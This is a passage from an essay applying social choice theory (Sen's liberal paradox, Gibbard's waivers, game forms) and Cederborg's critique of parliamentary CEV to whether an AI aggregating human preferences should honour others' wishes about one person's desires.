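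Scanlon acknowledged that protecting one person's choices reduces other people's control over their own. Ben loses little, since he keeps his ideal, his arguments and his own attractions. The father whose daughter craves a drug may lose much more, if she has heard everything he has to say and still doesn't want to stop.

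## The view that each person decides what concerns only herself

A procedure can count every preference, Ben's and the father's included, and still leave Ana in charge of her own desires by making her decisive over certain pairs of outcomes. Take two outcomes that are alike except that Ana desires only men in one and is bisexual in the other. If she prefers the one in which she desires only men, society ranks it higher, whatever anyone else prefers. Her preference prevails over those of the 99 people who outvoted her in the sum, and it would still prevail if there were a million of them.

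The economist Amartya Sen gave more everyday examples in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). If someone would rather have pink walls than white ones, or sleep on her back than on her belly, society should let her, even if most people would prefer otherwise. But Sen wanted to show that this modest idea conflicts with another that hardly anyone disputes.

### Sen's theorem

Sen considered rules that take everyone's ranking of the possible outcomes and produce a social ranking. He asked little of the social ranking, only that whenever society has to choose from some set of outcomes, at least one of them is unbeaten by the others. He then set three conditions:

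- The rule must work for any consistent rankings that people might have, however strange (unrestricted domain).
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher (the Pareto principle).
- At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of outcomes, whichever of the two they prefer (minimal liberty, which Sen called minimal liberalism).

The theorem is that no rule satisfies all three conditions. Minimal liberty is far weaker than anything a liberal would accept as enough, since a society could satisfy it while giving rights to only two people. The theorem applies to every rule of this kind, including any that an AI might use to combine extrapolated volitions or that developers might use to train it on human feedback.

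Sen's proof uses a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, a prude and a lewd man. Either the prude reads it, or the lewd man does, or nobody does. The prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but the thought of the prude reading it would please him even more. His last choice is that nobody reads it.

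The prude alone decides whether he reads the book or nobody does, and he prefers nobody, so society ranks "nobody" above "the prude". The lewd man alone decides whether he reads it or nobody does, and he prefers to read it, so society ranks "the lewd man" above "nobody". Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so by the Pareto principle society ranks "the prude" above "the lewd man". Society therefore has no best choice, because it ranks each of the three outcomes below another.

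The two men's rights both involve the outcome in which nobody reads the book, but the proof doesn't require this overlap. Suppose one person is decisive between outcomes a and b, and another between c and d. Let the first rank them d, a, b, c and the second b, c, d, a, and let everyone else also prefer d to a and b to c. Their rights put a above b and c above d, while unanimity puts b above c and d above a, so the result is again a cycle. If both people were decisive over the same pair, disagreeing about it would be enough to produce a contradiction.

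### Ana and Ben in place of the book

Suppose neither Ana nor Ben is bisexual, and consider three outcomes. In x only Ana becomes bisexual, in y only Ben does, and in z nobody does. Ana values staying as she is at 50 units. She values Ben's staying as he is at 60, because she expects he would be insufferable about being bisexual. Ben values becoming bisexual at 50 and Ana's becoming bisexual at 60.

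For Ana, z is therefore worth 110, x 60 and y 50. For Ben, x is worth 60, y 50 and z nothing. Outcomes x and z differ only in Ana's desires, and she prefers z, so her right ranks z above x. Outcomes y and z differ only in Ben's desires, and he prefers y, so his right ranks y above z. Both prefer x to y, so unanimity ranks x above y, which completes the cycle.

Suppose Ana cares a little less about Ben, so that his staying as he is is worth 40 to her instead of 60. She then values z at 90, y at 50 and x at 40. Because she ranks y above x, she and Ben no longer agree about that pair, and the Pareto principle doesn't apply to it. Only their rights now rank the outcomes, putting y above z and z above x. The unbeaten outcome is therefore y, in which Ben becomes bisexual and Ana doesn't.

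If Ana and Ben each cared only about their own desires, neither would rank x above y, because in x each gets the wrong desires by their own standards. They agree on x only because each has outside preferences that are stronger than their preferences about themselves. If Ana has no strong wishes about Ben, her right overrides his wish about her, however strong it is, and no contradiction arises.

A defender of Ana's right could conclude that the Pareto principle has less authority than it seems to. Respecting a unanimous preference usually looks safe because nobody has a complaint. But Ana does have a complaint about x, since she would have to give up desires she wants to keep. She prefers x to y only to stop Ben from having what he wants for himself.

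### When rights conflict with one another

Sen gave each person authority over a single pair of outcomes. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out in 1974 that most people would want more. If Ana's attractions are up to her, they should be up to her whether or not Ben is bisexual. Gibbard therefore considered rights over an issue, meaning a whole feature of the world. Such a right makes Ana decisive between any two outcomes that differ only in her attractions.

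Rights of this kind can conflict even without the Pareto principle. Suppose Ana wants to be like Ben, because she enjoys sharing things with him, while Ben wants to be different from Ana, because he likes being unusual. There are now four possibilities:

- If both are bisexual, Ben would rather not be, so his right favours the outcome in which only Ana is.
- If only Ana is bisexual, she would rather match Ben, so her right favours the outcome in which neither is.
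- If neither is bisexual, Ben would rather be, so his right favours the outcome in which only he is.
- If only Ben is bisexual, Ana would rather join him, so her right favours the outcome in which both are.

Leaving out preferences about other people doesn't obviously help. Ana wants her own attractions to match Ben's, which looks like a preference about herself. She has no view about what Ben should desire and would be equally happy with him either way.

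One repair gives a person the right to decide only when her preference is unconditional. Ana would have that right if she wanted to desire only men whatever Ben was like, but not if she wanted to match him. This removes the cycle, but it denies the right to anyone who wants to share a partner's faith or avoid resembling a parent, and such wants are common. It also doesn't solve Sen's problem, because in the case of x, y and z, Ana wants to stay the same whatever Ben does, and Ben wants to change whatever Ana does.

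### Suspending the rights of meddlers

In 1975, the mathematician Julian Blau proposed limiting the effect of meddlesome preferences. His test uses only the order in which a person ranks outcomes, so nobody has to measure how strongly people feel. Ana ranks z first, then x, then y. The choice between z and x concerns her own desires, and the choice between z and y concerns Ben's. Because x lies between z and y in her ranking, her preference for z over y counts as stronger than her preference for z over x. She therefore opposes Ben's change more strongly than she holds her wish about herself, which makes her meddlesome. Ben is meddlesome by the same test.

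When two people each have a right over one pair, Sen's contradiction arises only if both are meddlesome. A rule could therefore suspend their rights only when both are meddlesome, leaving the Pareto principle to rule out y. One reason to accept such a rule is that someone who cares more about her neighbour's desires than about her own is perhaps in a poor position to demand that the neighbour not interfere with hers.

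But a right against interference is most useful among people who want to interfere. Under Blau's limit, Ana would lose control of her desires because of an opinion about Ben that she may never have acted on. Suspending only the Pareto principle would also remove the contradiction and would leave both of them in control of their own desires.

The test also fails in larger groups, where weak wishes can add up. The 100 people who would each lose 50 units and gain 99 if an AI made all of them bisexual would all prefer that to no change. But starting from the outcome in which all change, each person in turn would rather have her own orientation back, and she is decisive about that. A hundred such steps lead to no change, which everybody likes less. Yet no one is meddlesome by Blau's test, since nobody cares nearly as much about any one neighbour as about herself.

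Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on rules than on people coming to value one another's freedom to choose. Ana would benefit if Ben came to value hers, but the hope that he will stop caring whom she desires is itself a wish about another person's values. If an AI changed Ben's values to make him more tolerant, he could object on the same grounds as Ana.

### Rights that people waive

Gibbard's own solution was to keep people's rights but treat a right as waived when using it would leave its holder worse off. In his example, Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would rather marry a willing judge than stay single. Edwin wants to stay single but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. If Edwin insists on staying single, Angelina will use her right to marry the judge, the outcome Edwin likes least. Gibbard's rule therefore treats Edwin's right to stay single as waived,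 and the two marry.

Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, restates the rule precisely. A person waives her right to outcome x over outcome y if other people could use their own rights, or preferences that everyone shares, to move society from x to an outcome she likes no better than y.

Under this rule, Ana waives her right to z over x because, if she insisted on z, Ben could use his right to reach y, which she likes less than x. Ben doesn't waive his right to y over z, because z is his last choice and insisting can't leave him worse off. Society then chooses x, so Ana becomes bisexual and Ben doesn't. They both prefer x to y, but Ana has lost the desires her right was supposed to protect.

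The word "waive" suggests that Ana agreed to this, but the rule bases the waiver on her ranking alone. If an AI asked her, she might say that she would rather keep her right and put up with a bisexual Ben than let anyone trade away her desires.

Karni identifies two further problems. One is that the choice can depend on outcomes that society doesn't choose. Suppose the AI discovers that Ben's attractions can't be changed, which rules out y. Ana no longer has a reason to waive her right, so society now chooses z instead of x, even though both were available all along and nobody's feelings about either have changed. Karni comments that if we regard the chosen outcomes as just, justice becomes relative to what is feasible.

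The other problem is that people can gain by lying. Suppose Angelina would rather stay single than marry the judge. If she reports this honestly, Edwin keeps his right and both stay single. If she pretends to prefer the judge, Edwin's right lapses and she gets to marry him, as she wanted. Edwin could lie in turn by saying he would rather she married the judge than him. His right would then stand, and she would have to marry the judge or back down. An AI that could read people's wants directly would be much harder to deceive, although Ben might still gain by cultivating a stronger wish about Ana before the AI read his wants.

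### Preferences their holders do not want counted

A mother may hope that her son will marry within the family's religion and still be appalled if an official took her hope into account when deciding whom he could marry. She can consistently keep her hope while thinking it should carry no weight in this decision.

In 1976, Sen used this distinction to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003) explain in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* that his solution relies on a "liberal individual", who wants society to count only those of his preferences that are compatible with other people's preferences about their own protected matters.

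Suppose Ana is liberal in this sense and Ben is not. Ben has a protected preference for y over z. Ana prefers z to x and x to y, which together conflict with his preference. She can remove the conflict by keeping her preference about herself, z over x, and asking society not to count her preference for x over y. The Pareto principle then doesn't apply to x and y, because not everyone has a counted preference for x over y. Ben's right puts y above z and Ana's puts z above x, so society chooses y. One liberal person is enough to resolve the conflict, and the result would be the same if Ben were the liberal one.

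Ana and Ben both still prefer x to y, so in one sense the rule leaves both of them worse off than they could be. The defence is that a shared preference has authority only because people want society to act on it, and Ana has said that she doesn't want society to act on hers. This also answers the complaint against Dworkin's rule, because Ana, rather than a theorist, decides which of her wishes are too nosey to count.

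As with Yudkowsky's filter, Ana can withdraw her own preferences but not Ben's. Sen's proposal leaves the decision to the person who has the wish, whereas Cederborg's consent rule gives a say to the person the wish is about. Sen's proposal works well for people who already respect one another's choices, but if nobody in a society is willing to withdraw a preference, his theorem applies in full.

### Rights that come before the ranking

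In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) rejected the idea that rights are instructions for ranking outcomes. Nobody distributes husbands and wives in a free society. Who ends up with whom results from many decisions that different people are entitled to make. Nozick answered Sen similarly, arguing that people fix certain features of the world by exercising their rights, and society chooses only among the possibilities that remain. If Ana fixes her attractions and Ben fixes his, they arrive at y, and society has nothing left to rank.

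The economist M. J. Farrell put a similar point formally in 1976. He argued that a liberal would say there is no social choice to make between x and z, rather than that Ana should be decisive between them. He proposed grouping outcomes that differ only in private matters. Society would choose a group, and private decisions would determine the outcome within it. Since x and z differ only in Ana's private matters, and y and z only in Ben's, all three belong to one group. But Gotoh and colleagues quote Farrell's admission that drawing the groups would be a major political battle, with some people wanting to leave much more to individuals than others do.

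Later theorists described rights as game forms. A game form lists the actions each person may take and the outcome of each combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. The simplest game form for Ana and Ben lets each choose whether to stay the same or change. This adds a fourth outcome, in which both become bisexual. With the original numbers, they value the outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
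|---|---|---|
| Neither changes (z) | 110 | 0 |
| Only Ben changes (y) | 50 | 50 |
| Only Ana changes (x) | 60 | 60 |
| Both change | 0 | 110 |

Ana gets 50 more by staying the same, and Ben gets 50 more by changing, whatever the other does. So they end up with y, which gives them 50 each, although x would have given them 60 each. Game forms therefore remove the cycle but not the conflict with the Pareto principle. Gotoh and colleagues note that several other versions of Sen's conflict also reappear in game forms.

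Gibbard's conflict also reappears. If Ana wants to match Ben and he wants to differ from her, one of them always has a reason to switch, so the game has no stable outcome. *Nash Consistent Representation of Constitutions* (Peleg, Peters and Storcken, 2001) responds by looking for game forms that give people the powers a constitution assigns them and have a stable outcome whatever people prefer.

Game forms also leave open who should have which rights. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, illustrate this with a smoker and a non-smoker who share a train compartment. The smoker would like to smoke, preferably alone, and the non-smoker would rather leave than breathe smoke. The railway can adopt either of two game forms. Under one, the smoker may light up and the non-smoker may leave, so the smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves. Under the other, the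 smoker needs the non-smoker's permission, so nobody smokes and both stay. The passengers' preferences are the same under both, and the railway's choice determines which passenger gets their way.

A rule under which an AI changes Ana's desires only at her request is a game form, and so is a rule under which it changes them at Ben's request. When other theorists offered game forms as an improvement on his account, Sen replied that people should not be too impressed by the form, and that the important question was how society decides which actions to allow.

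Ana's attractions can vary while everything about Ben stays the same, but this does little to show that they concern only her. Gotoh and colleagues point out that the same is true of smoking. A smoker can smoke whether or not anyone objects, but smoking in a shared space is still not a private matter. They contrast smoking with shirt colour, which people can uncontroversially leave to the wearer. Ben would have to argue that Ana's attractions are more like smoking than like shirt colour. That is difficult if they affect him only through his own disapproval. Ana's boyfriend would have a better case, because her desires make a great difference to his life.

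Suzumura and Yoshihara propose that society choose the game form democratically. People first judge the possible systems of rights by both their outcomes and the value of the procedure itself, then play the game they have chosen. Suzumura and Yoshihara show that under certain conditions this can produce a liberal system. But Ben's views about who should control Ana's desires count at the first stage, so his wish can still count, as an opinion about rights. Under their proposal, society also adopts the system before people's preferences about outcomes are known. An AI that had already extrapolated everyone's values would know what each system would lead to, and anyone it informed could choose a system simply to get a particular outcome.

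### Rights over what nobody chooses

People don't choose their attractions the way they choose shirts or sleeping positions, so a game form can't simply list "desire only men" among Ana's permitted actions. It can list actions that affect her desires, such as moving to another town, seeing a therapist, or refusing to let an AI alter her mind. A right to refuse would stop the AI from carrying out Ben's wish directly, but it would not protect her if her attractions changed gradually over years spent among Ben's friends, because nobody would have taken a forbidden action.

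Sen's version suits desires better in this respect, because Ana can be decisive without doing anything. If she prefers the outcome in which she desires only men, society must rank it higher, even if she has no power to bring it about. Her preference about the desire counts, not the desire itself. If the daughter who craves a drug would rather not crave it, her preference decides the matter, and her father gets his wish because she shares it. If she wants to keep the craving, her preference overrides his.

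Sen takes each person's ranking as given, but a change in Ana's desires may also change her ranking. The right protects her present desires only if the rule uses the ranking she had before any change, including any change that extrapolation produces.

A waiver is harder to justify for desires than for marriages. Ana can't decide to be attracted to women the way Edwin can decide to marry, so she would need an AI or some other outside help to carry out her side of the bargain. Once her desires had changed, she might no longer mind whether Ben kept his side, and would then have little reason to enforce the agreement.

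Sen's 1976 proposal avoids these difficulties because it doesn't ask anyone to control a desire. Ben may be unable to stop wishing that Ana were bisexual, just as she is unable to start wanting women. But he can keep the wish and still ask that nobody act on it.

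## The view that preferences about a person need her consent

Under Thomas Cederborg's consent rule, Ana decides whether Ben's wish about her counts, a decision Sen's 1976 proposal left to Ben alone. Cederborg arrived at the rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* by asking how CEV could go badly wrong for an ordinary person even if the AI worked exactly as its designers intended.

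### A parliament of delegates

Cederborg criticizes parliamentary CEV (PCEV), in which a delegate represents each person's extrapolated volition. The delegates bargain and then vote on what the AI should do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested a parliament in 2009 for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed his suggestion in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, giving each theory delegates in proportion to that person's confidence in it.

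Arbital borrows the idea for CEV because it lets a minority's delegate put most of her limited influence into the decision she cares about most. Vegans, for example, would not have to seize control of the AI to protect animals, since few other people would gain much from hurting them.

Ana cares fifty times as much about her attractions as anyone else does, which seems to put her in a good position, but what she can get by bargaining depends on what the delegates expect if they fail to agree. Under PCEV's random-dictator baseline, they must bargain as though the AI would then pick one vote at random and carry it out, although it never actually does so.

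The imaginary draw protects minorities. Without it, a bloc of 51% that agreed about everything could do whatever it liked to the other 49%, even to satisfy a very mild preference. The draw gives the bloc a 49% chance of losing everything, and so a reason to compromise.

The draw gives less protection to someone who is alone in what she wants. If 99 of 100 people want Ana to be bisexual, she loses the draw 99 times in 100, so she starts with an expected loss of 49.5 of her 50 units. Her delegate then has to win her desires back in exchange for supporting other people on matters they care about more. This may well succeed, since each of them cares so little about her, but she would be making concessions just to be left alone.

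### What 1% of people could demand

In Cederborg's thought experiment, a small group of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt these heretics as much as possible. This is their sincere moral view, not a bargaining tactic. Yudkowsky's note, added to Arbital in 2023, includes figures for how much power the baseline would give such people.

Let 1% of people want to create a hell that is worth -100 to everyone else. Any other dictator would create a world worth +1 to each person outside that 1%, and getting nothing at all is worth 0. For someone in the majority, the baseline is worth

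0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (-100) = 0.99 - 1.00 = -0.01.

Getting nothing is better than that, so the majority's delegates would let the 1% use all the world's resources as they pleased in exchange for a promise not to create hell.

More generally, a group that makes up a share *p* of the population can demand everything if the harm it wants to do is more than (1 - *p*)/*p* times as large as the good that anyone else would do. The harm must be more than 99 times as large for a group of 1%, and about a million times as large for one person in a million. Cederborg doesn't think this would be much of an obstacle, because he expects that a very capable AI could devise something far worse than anything we can picture.

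The majority can also end up with an outcome worth far less than zero. If the hell is worth -1,000,000, the baseline is worth about -9,999, so the majority's delegates would vote for a guaranteed outcome worth -9,000. In Cederborg's original version, the fanatics give up their small chance of the maximum punishment in return for a lesser punishment that everyone votes for, including the victims' own delegates.

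A reviewer of the post suggested a smaller example with some cake and five people, one of them a sadist. Any of the other four would share out the cake, worth 1 to each of them, while the sadist would give each of them a spanking worth -5. If each of the five has an equal chance of deciding, the baseline for each of the four is 0.8 - 1.0 = -0.2. They would do better to let the sadist have all the cake, which would leave them at 0.

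Cederborg later described a variant that comes closer to Ben's wish. The fanatics offer to spare any heretic who converts and votes for punishing the rest. Many would accept, and the fanatics would have changed those heretics' values through a threat that only the voting procedure made possible.

Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably notice the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

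Other readers were less worried. One doubted that anybody would still want eternal torture for others after proper reflection, and suggested that future minds, unlike minds shaped by evolution, might be able to feel happiness as intense as their worst suffering. If the worst outcome were only as bad as the best is good, the fanatics would need to be half the population before they could demand everything. Cederborg answered that in any population, PCEV gives an advantage to people who want to hurt others, and the largest advantage to those who want to hurt them most. This seems right, but if such people are rare and mild, the advantage could be small.

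Another commenter said that a version of CEV with such terrible results is not a proper version of CEV. That may defend the term "CEV", but it doesn't help designers recognize a proper version before they build one. PCEV had been public for years before anyone pointed out this flaw.

### Rescaling everyone's preferences

Cederborg has since extended his argument to procedures that put everyone's preferences on a common scale and then add them up. In one of these, variance normalisation, the AI scores every possible outcome for each person, then rescales the scores so that each person's have the same variance (a measure of how widely they spread around their average). This looks fair, since nobody can gain influence merely by having larger numbers.

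But it gives enormous influence to someone who wants one outcome and finds all others equally worthless. His scores hardly vary, so the AI has to stretch them a great deal. With a million outcomes, his favourite ends up about 1,000 units above the rest. For someone who likes half the outcomes and dislikes the other half, the gap is only 2 units. He can therefore outvote almost 500 such people, even if they all dislike his favourite. An AI that could rearrange the world would be choosing among far more than a million outcomes, and Cederborg concludes that one person with a single favourite could outvote billions.

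Ben could benefit from this without any malice. If ten people will each either be bisexual or not, there are 1,024 possible outcomes. Ben values only the outcome in which all ten are bisexual. The other nine, including Ana, each care only about not becoming bisexual themselves. After rescaling, Ben's favourite outcome is about 32 units above all the others. Each of the other nine loses 2 units by becoming bisexual. Their total loss of 18 is less than Ben's gain, so the AI changes all nine.

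If Ben were equally pleased by each additional bisexual person, each would be worth only about 0.63 to him after rescaling, and he would lose to each of the nine. The procedure gives him more influence because he is satisfied only if everyone is bisexual.

### Influence over preferences about oneself

Yudkowsky blamed the random-dictator baseline. Cederborg thinks the problem is more basic, because removing the baseline again lets a narrow majority do as it likes, and rescaling also harms some people. He asks us to imagine being Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence over the project. In each of these designs, a very powerful AI adopts preferences about Steve, and billions of other people determine which ones. Steve has no meaningful influence over that choice, so he has no good reason to expect that the AI will want to help him rather than hurt him.

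Cederborg calls any AI that does what a group wants a "Group AI" and argues that no Group AI can give Steve this influence. His example is very close to Ana's case. Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who likes doing it. Everyone else wants him to become someone who doesn't. They all feel equally strongly, they agree about everything else, and none of them has any view about personal autonomy. A Group AI will change Dave, while an AI that gives him real influence over preferences about him will leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that protecting people like Dave requires giving up CEV.

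The example assumes that nobody values autonomy. Many people do, and a group that valued it enough could want an AI to let each person decide about herself. CEV might then protect Ana very well. But she would have this protection only as long as other people's extrapolated volitions favoured it, and Cederborg wants her to have it from the start.

That invites Yudkowsky's older objection that designers who build in such a protection are settling a disputed moral question for everybody. Cederborg replies that a group has no will until somebody chooses a way to resolve its members' disagreements. Different ways produce different wills, so there is no prior will of humanity for the protection to override. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats what humanity wants as an existing fact, but it is weaker against individuals, whose objections exist before anyone makes that choice. Cederborg accepts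 that a fanatic would find his proposal morally abhorrent, and he thinks any tolerable proposal must disappoint such a person.

In Cederborg's modified version of PCEV, the AI ignores a preference about Steve unless it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The same rule protects everyone else. The fanatics' delegates can then no longer threaten anyone with hell, and the -100 disappears from the calculation. Cederborg presents this as one of many possible designs. He thinks people need influence over how the AI treats preferences about them for it to be safe, but that this is far from sufficient.

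He prefers it to a list of forbidden preferences, such as sadistic or hostile ones, because he doubts that anyone could complete the list. Someone might want heretics punished without hating them, because the universe would seem better arranged that way. A designer who didn't foresee this motive would leave it off the list, but Steve could still refuse consent.

### Kind wishes

The rule excludes the views of the malicious Ben and the moralistic Ben unless Ana would approve of counting them. It also handles Carla's wish that Ana desire her, which Dworkin's rule could not. That wish isn't concern for Ana's well-being, so it needs Ana's approval. A film star could likewise refuse to have the wishes of a million admirers counted.

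The benevolent Ben's wish is much harder to exclude, because it looks like the kind of concern that the first part of the rule allows. Her approval is then unnecessary. If 99 people share his wish, they outweigh her by 99 to 50, as in the simple sum. The rule might even allow the wishes of some fanatics, if they sincerely believed that suffering would purify the heretics' souls.

Cederborg says that his rule works on any common-sense reading of its terms, and for hell he is probably right. For milder wishes, a great deal depends on what counts as concern:

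- If a sincere motive is enough, Ben's wish counts, and so does the wish of Ana's devout aunt that she desire nobody but a husband.
- If the wish must also be for something that is really good for Ana, the AI needs a theory of what is good for people, and whoever supplies that theory has a large say over Ana's desires.
- If Ana's own standards decide what is good for her, Ben's wish fails. But then the first part of the rule adds little to the second, because she would usually approve of wishes that meet her standards.

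The simplest fix is to drop the first part and require the person's approval for every wish about her. This would change less than it seems to, because nearly everyone would approve of others wanting them to be healthy and safe. It would be a bigger problem for people who can't form a view, such as Yudkowsky's six-month-old, whose parents want him to grow up human. An AI would have to guess what such an infant would approve of, and it could hardly do that without some idea of what is good for infants.

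A narrower repair keeps the first part for wishes about what happens to a person and requires her approval for wishes about what she desires or values. Other people's concern could then help Ana get food, medicine and company without her having to approve each wish. Ben's wish would need her consent, however kind it was. The father's wish that his daughter stop craving a drug would also need the daughter's consent, but she might well give it after reflection, since many people who crave a drug would rather not. This repair fits Ana's complaint best, because even a kind change to her desires removes the point of view from which she could have objected. But it would not help a daughter who reflected, refused consent and went on being harmed.

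### Evidence on what people want for others

A defender of Cederborg's original wording might hope that real concern adapts to the person it is for, so that a truly benevolent Ben would come to want whatever Ana wants for herself. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) reports an experiment that is relevant to this hope.

Some participants were assigned to be Choice Architects and others to be Choosers. A Choice Architect saw three options, each combining a payment that day with another six months later. A Chooser could get more money early only by accepting less in total. The Choice Architect decided which options to make available and had to leave at least one. She could also write the Chooser any message she liked or mark an option with a warning, so she didn't have to remove an option just to express an opinion about it.

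The Chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the available option he had ranked highest. A Choice Architect could therefore change only what he got, and could not spare him the effort of resisting temptation.

When one option was nothing now and 15 later, 15% of Choice Architects withheld the option of 2 now and 9 later, and 31% withheld the option of 4 now and 2 later. They generally believed that their restrictions helped the Choosers, and those who restricted more believed it more strongly. Ambuehl and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the Choice Architects simply enjoyed control.

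The more patient a Choice Architect was with her own money, the more patience she imposed on others. Ambuehl and colleagues call this "ideals-projective paternalism". If the Choice Architects had been trying to save others from a weakness they saw in themselves, the strictest would instead have been those who made impatient choices and regretted them. The researchers found a similar pattern outside the laboratory task, where people who drank less were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

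Choice Architects imposed considerably more patience on Choosers who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than on those who said they were content with their impatience. They would therefore probably be more lenient with Ana, who is content. But even people with no libertarian leanings gave weight to Choosers' preferences only up to a point, and would not tolerate choices they thought too impatient.

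The Choice Architects also wrongly assumed that other people's choices would resemble their own. As a result, patient and impatient Choice Architects expected their restrictions to make a difference about equally often. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were misguided even by the Choice Architects' own standards.

Extrapolation would correct this last mistake, because an informed Ben would know how Ana differs from him. But a person can project her ideals onto others either because she thinks they share her values or because she thinks her values are right and theirs are not. Better information removes the first reason, but it wouldn't change the wishes of a benevolent Ben who thinks that bisexuality is a better way to be.

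The experiment concerned small sums of money, and the Choice Architects limited what people could get but didn't change what they wanted. Most of them left even the most impatient option available. So the experiment doesn't show that most people would want to alter a friend's sexuality, but it does show that a helper's own ideal can shape a good deal of what they sincerely want for someone else. This is enough to make the first part of Cederborg's rule unsafe for Ana.

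### Which preferences are about Ana

Both parts of the rule apply only to preferences about a person, and Ben can describe his wish without mentioning Ana. He might say that he wants humanity to be a bisexual species, or that he wants to live among people who are open to everyone. Cederborg's fanatics also have a general wish, that every heretic be punished, including those they have never heard of. For this reason, Cederborg answered that it would not help to let people have all knowledge of their existence deleted from others' minds, as a commenter had proposed.

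Wording therefore can't determine whether a preference is about Ana. A better test, which borrows Sen's pairs of outcomes, compares two worlds that differ only in what Ana desires. If Ben prefers one of them, his preference is to that extent about her. His wish for a bisexual species is about Ana by this test, because if she were the only person who wasn't bisexual, he would prefer the world in which she was.

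This test misses some preferences. A fanatic may say that he cares only about the AI's character, and that an AI that spares heretics is too unethical to run the world. He can't compare two worlds that differ only in how the heretics fare, because the AI's conduct would differ too. If we widened the test to cover any preference that the AI can't satisfy without doing something to Ana, it would also count someone's wish for a new road through her town as a preference about her.

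The rule also covers only the people whose volitions the AI consults. In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates vast numbers of new minds that a heretic cares about and makes them suffer. The heretic can block this if the wish behind it is to hurt him, because that wish is about him. He can't block a wish to create suffering minds for some other reason, however much it horrifies him, and the minds can't refuse because they don't exist yet. Someone with such a wish could still use it as a threat.

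The view also has difficulty with people who need protection from others. Ana wants a man who stalks her to stay away. Her wish is about what he does, doesn't come from concern for his well-being, and would never get his approval, so the view, read literally, implies that the AI should ignore it. It should also ignore his wish to be near her, because she doesn't approve of that. The AI has to recognize that Ana's wish is partly about her own safety and that this part needs nobody else's approval. That gives the right answer here, but it requires dividing wishes into a part about oneself and a part about someone else, which Dworkin found difficult.

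### Which Ana has to approve

Cederborg's rule depends on whether Steve "would approve", but it doesn't specify whether the present Steve or an extrapolated one decides. The present Ana may misunderstand what the AI is asking. She might take a friend's wish that she were less afraid of flying as an insult, refuse to let the AI count it, and later regret refusing.

An extrapolated Ana would understand the question. But if fifty imagined years among Ben's friends have already changed her, she will gladly approve of Ben's wish on the present Ana's behalf.

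People who want others to change may be too confident that reflection will lead them to agree. The experiment in *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) again used Choice Architects, this time for decisions about risk. The Architects believed that, given time, the average person would take less risk and come closer to the Architects' own ideal. Yet they used waiting periods to supplement a cap on risk, not to replace it. A designer who shared Ben's ideal might similarly expect any good extrapolation of Ana to end in her approval, and treat her refusal as a sign that the extrapolation had not gone far enough.

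One safeguard is to ask a version of Ana who knows the facts and Ben's reasons but has had no simulated contact with people who want to change her. The AI could also require the present Ana to agree, as in the proposal to act only on wishes that people's present and idealized selves share. This requirement would block some welcome improvements, but that seems acceptable when she would be unable to regret the change afterwards.

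Under Cederborg's wording, the person approves of the AI taking a preference about her into account. Ana might agree to let the AI consider Ben's wish out of politeness, then find that 99 such wishes had outweighed her own. An informed Ana would foresee this and refuse, but it would be safer to require her approval of the change itself.

Other people can also bargain for her consent. In a parliament, other delegates could offer Ana's delegate a larger share of resources for letting Ben's wish count, or withhold their support on everything else until she did. Many people would consider the offer fair and the boycott coercive. The rule removes threats to harm Ana directly, but it leaves open how much pressure other people may put on her to consent.

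### The risk of deadlock

If an AI needs each person's approval for whatever concerns her, it might be unable to do anything. Cederborg himself raised this objection to a different repair of PCEV, under which delegates could vote only for outcomes that leave nobody worse off. He argued that among billions of people, every possible action, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off, so the delegates would have no options left to vote for.

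His own rule avoids this because it filters which preferences count and gives nobody a veto over actions. If Ana refuses to let Ben's wish count, the AI can still act on everyone's preferences about their own lives, including hers. For example, it can build a hospital that Ana would rather not have in her town, because the people who want to use it have preferences about their own health.

If a preference counts as being about Ana whenever satisfying it affects her, she again has a veto over almost any wish with consequences in her town, including the patients' wish for a hospital. This wide test would cover a cunning fanatic's preference, but it would also prevent the AI from doing almost anything. The narrow test would keep the AI useful but wouldn't cover the fanatic's preference. A designer could apply the wide test only to severe harms and to changes in what people desire, and use the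 narrow one for everything else. Someone would still have to decide which harms are severe, and the fanatics would not accept the decision.

Even under the narrow test, two people can block each other's wishes about a matter they share. Ana's boyfriend wants her to keep desiring him, and she wants him to be less jealous. Each wish is about what the other desires or feels, and each of them might refuse to let the other's wish count. The AI would then leave them both as they are, and they would have to talk it over.

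## Whether anyone has desires that are independent of other people

Ana's objection to Ben assumes that her desires were her own before he took an interest in them, which Ben could dispute. Ana grew up in a town where nearly everyone expected girls to fall in love with boys. Their expectation may have had little effect on which sex attracts her, but it surely influenced what she finds romantic, how she dates and whether she ever wondered if she was attracted to women. If other people's wishes have shaped her desires since birth, Ben can ask why she objects only to his.

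### Adaptive preferences

Ben's case is strongest if Ana's past was more complicated than she remembers. Suppose that at fourteen she felt drawn to a girl, sensed that nobody around her would accept it, and lost the desire without noticing. Philosophers would call her resulting preference adaptive, meaning that she unconsciously adjusted it to the options she thought she had.

Jon Elster explained the idea in *Sour grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If we go by the fox's preferences, he loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

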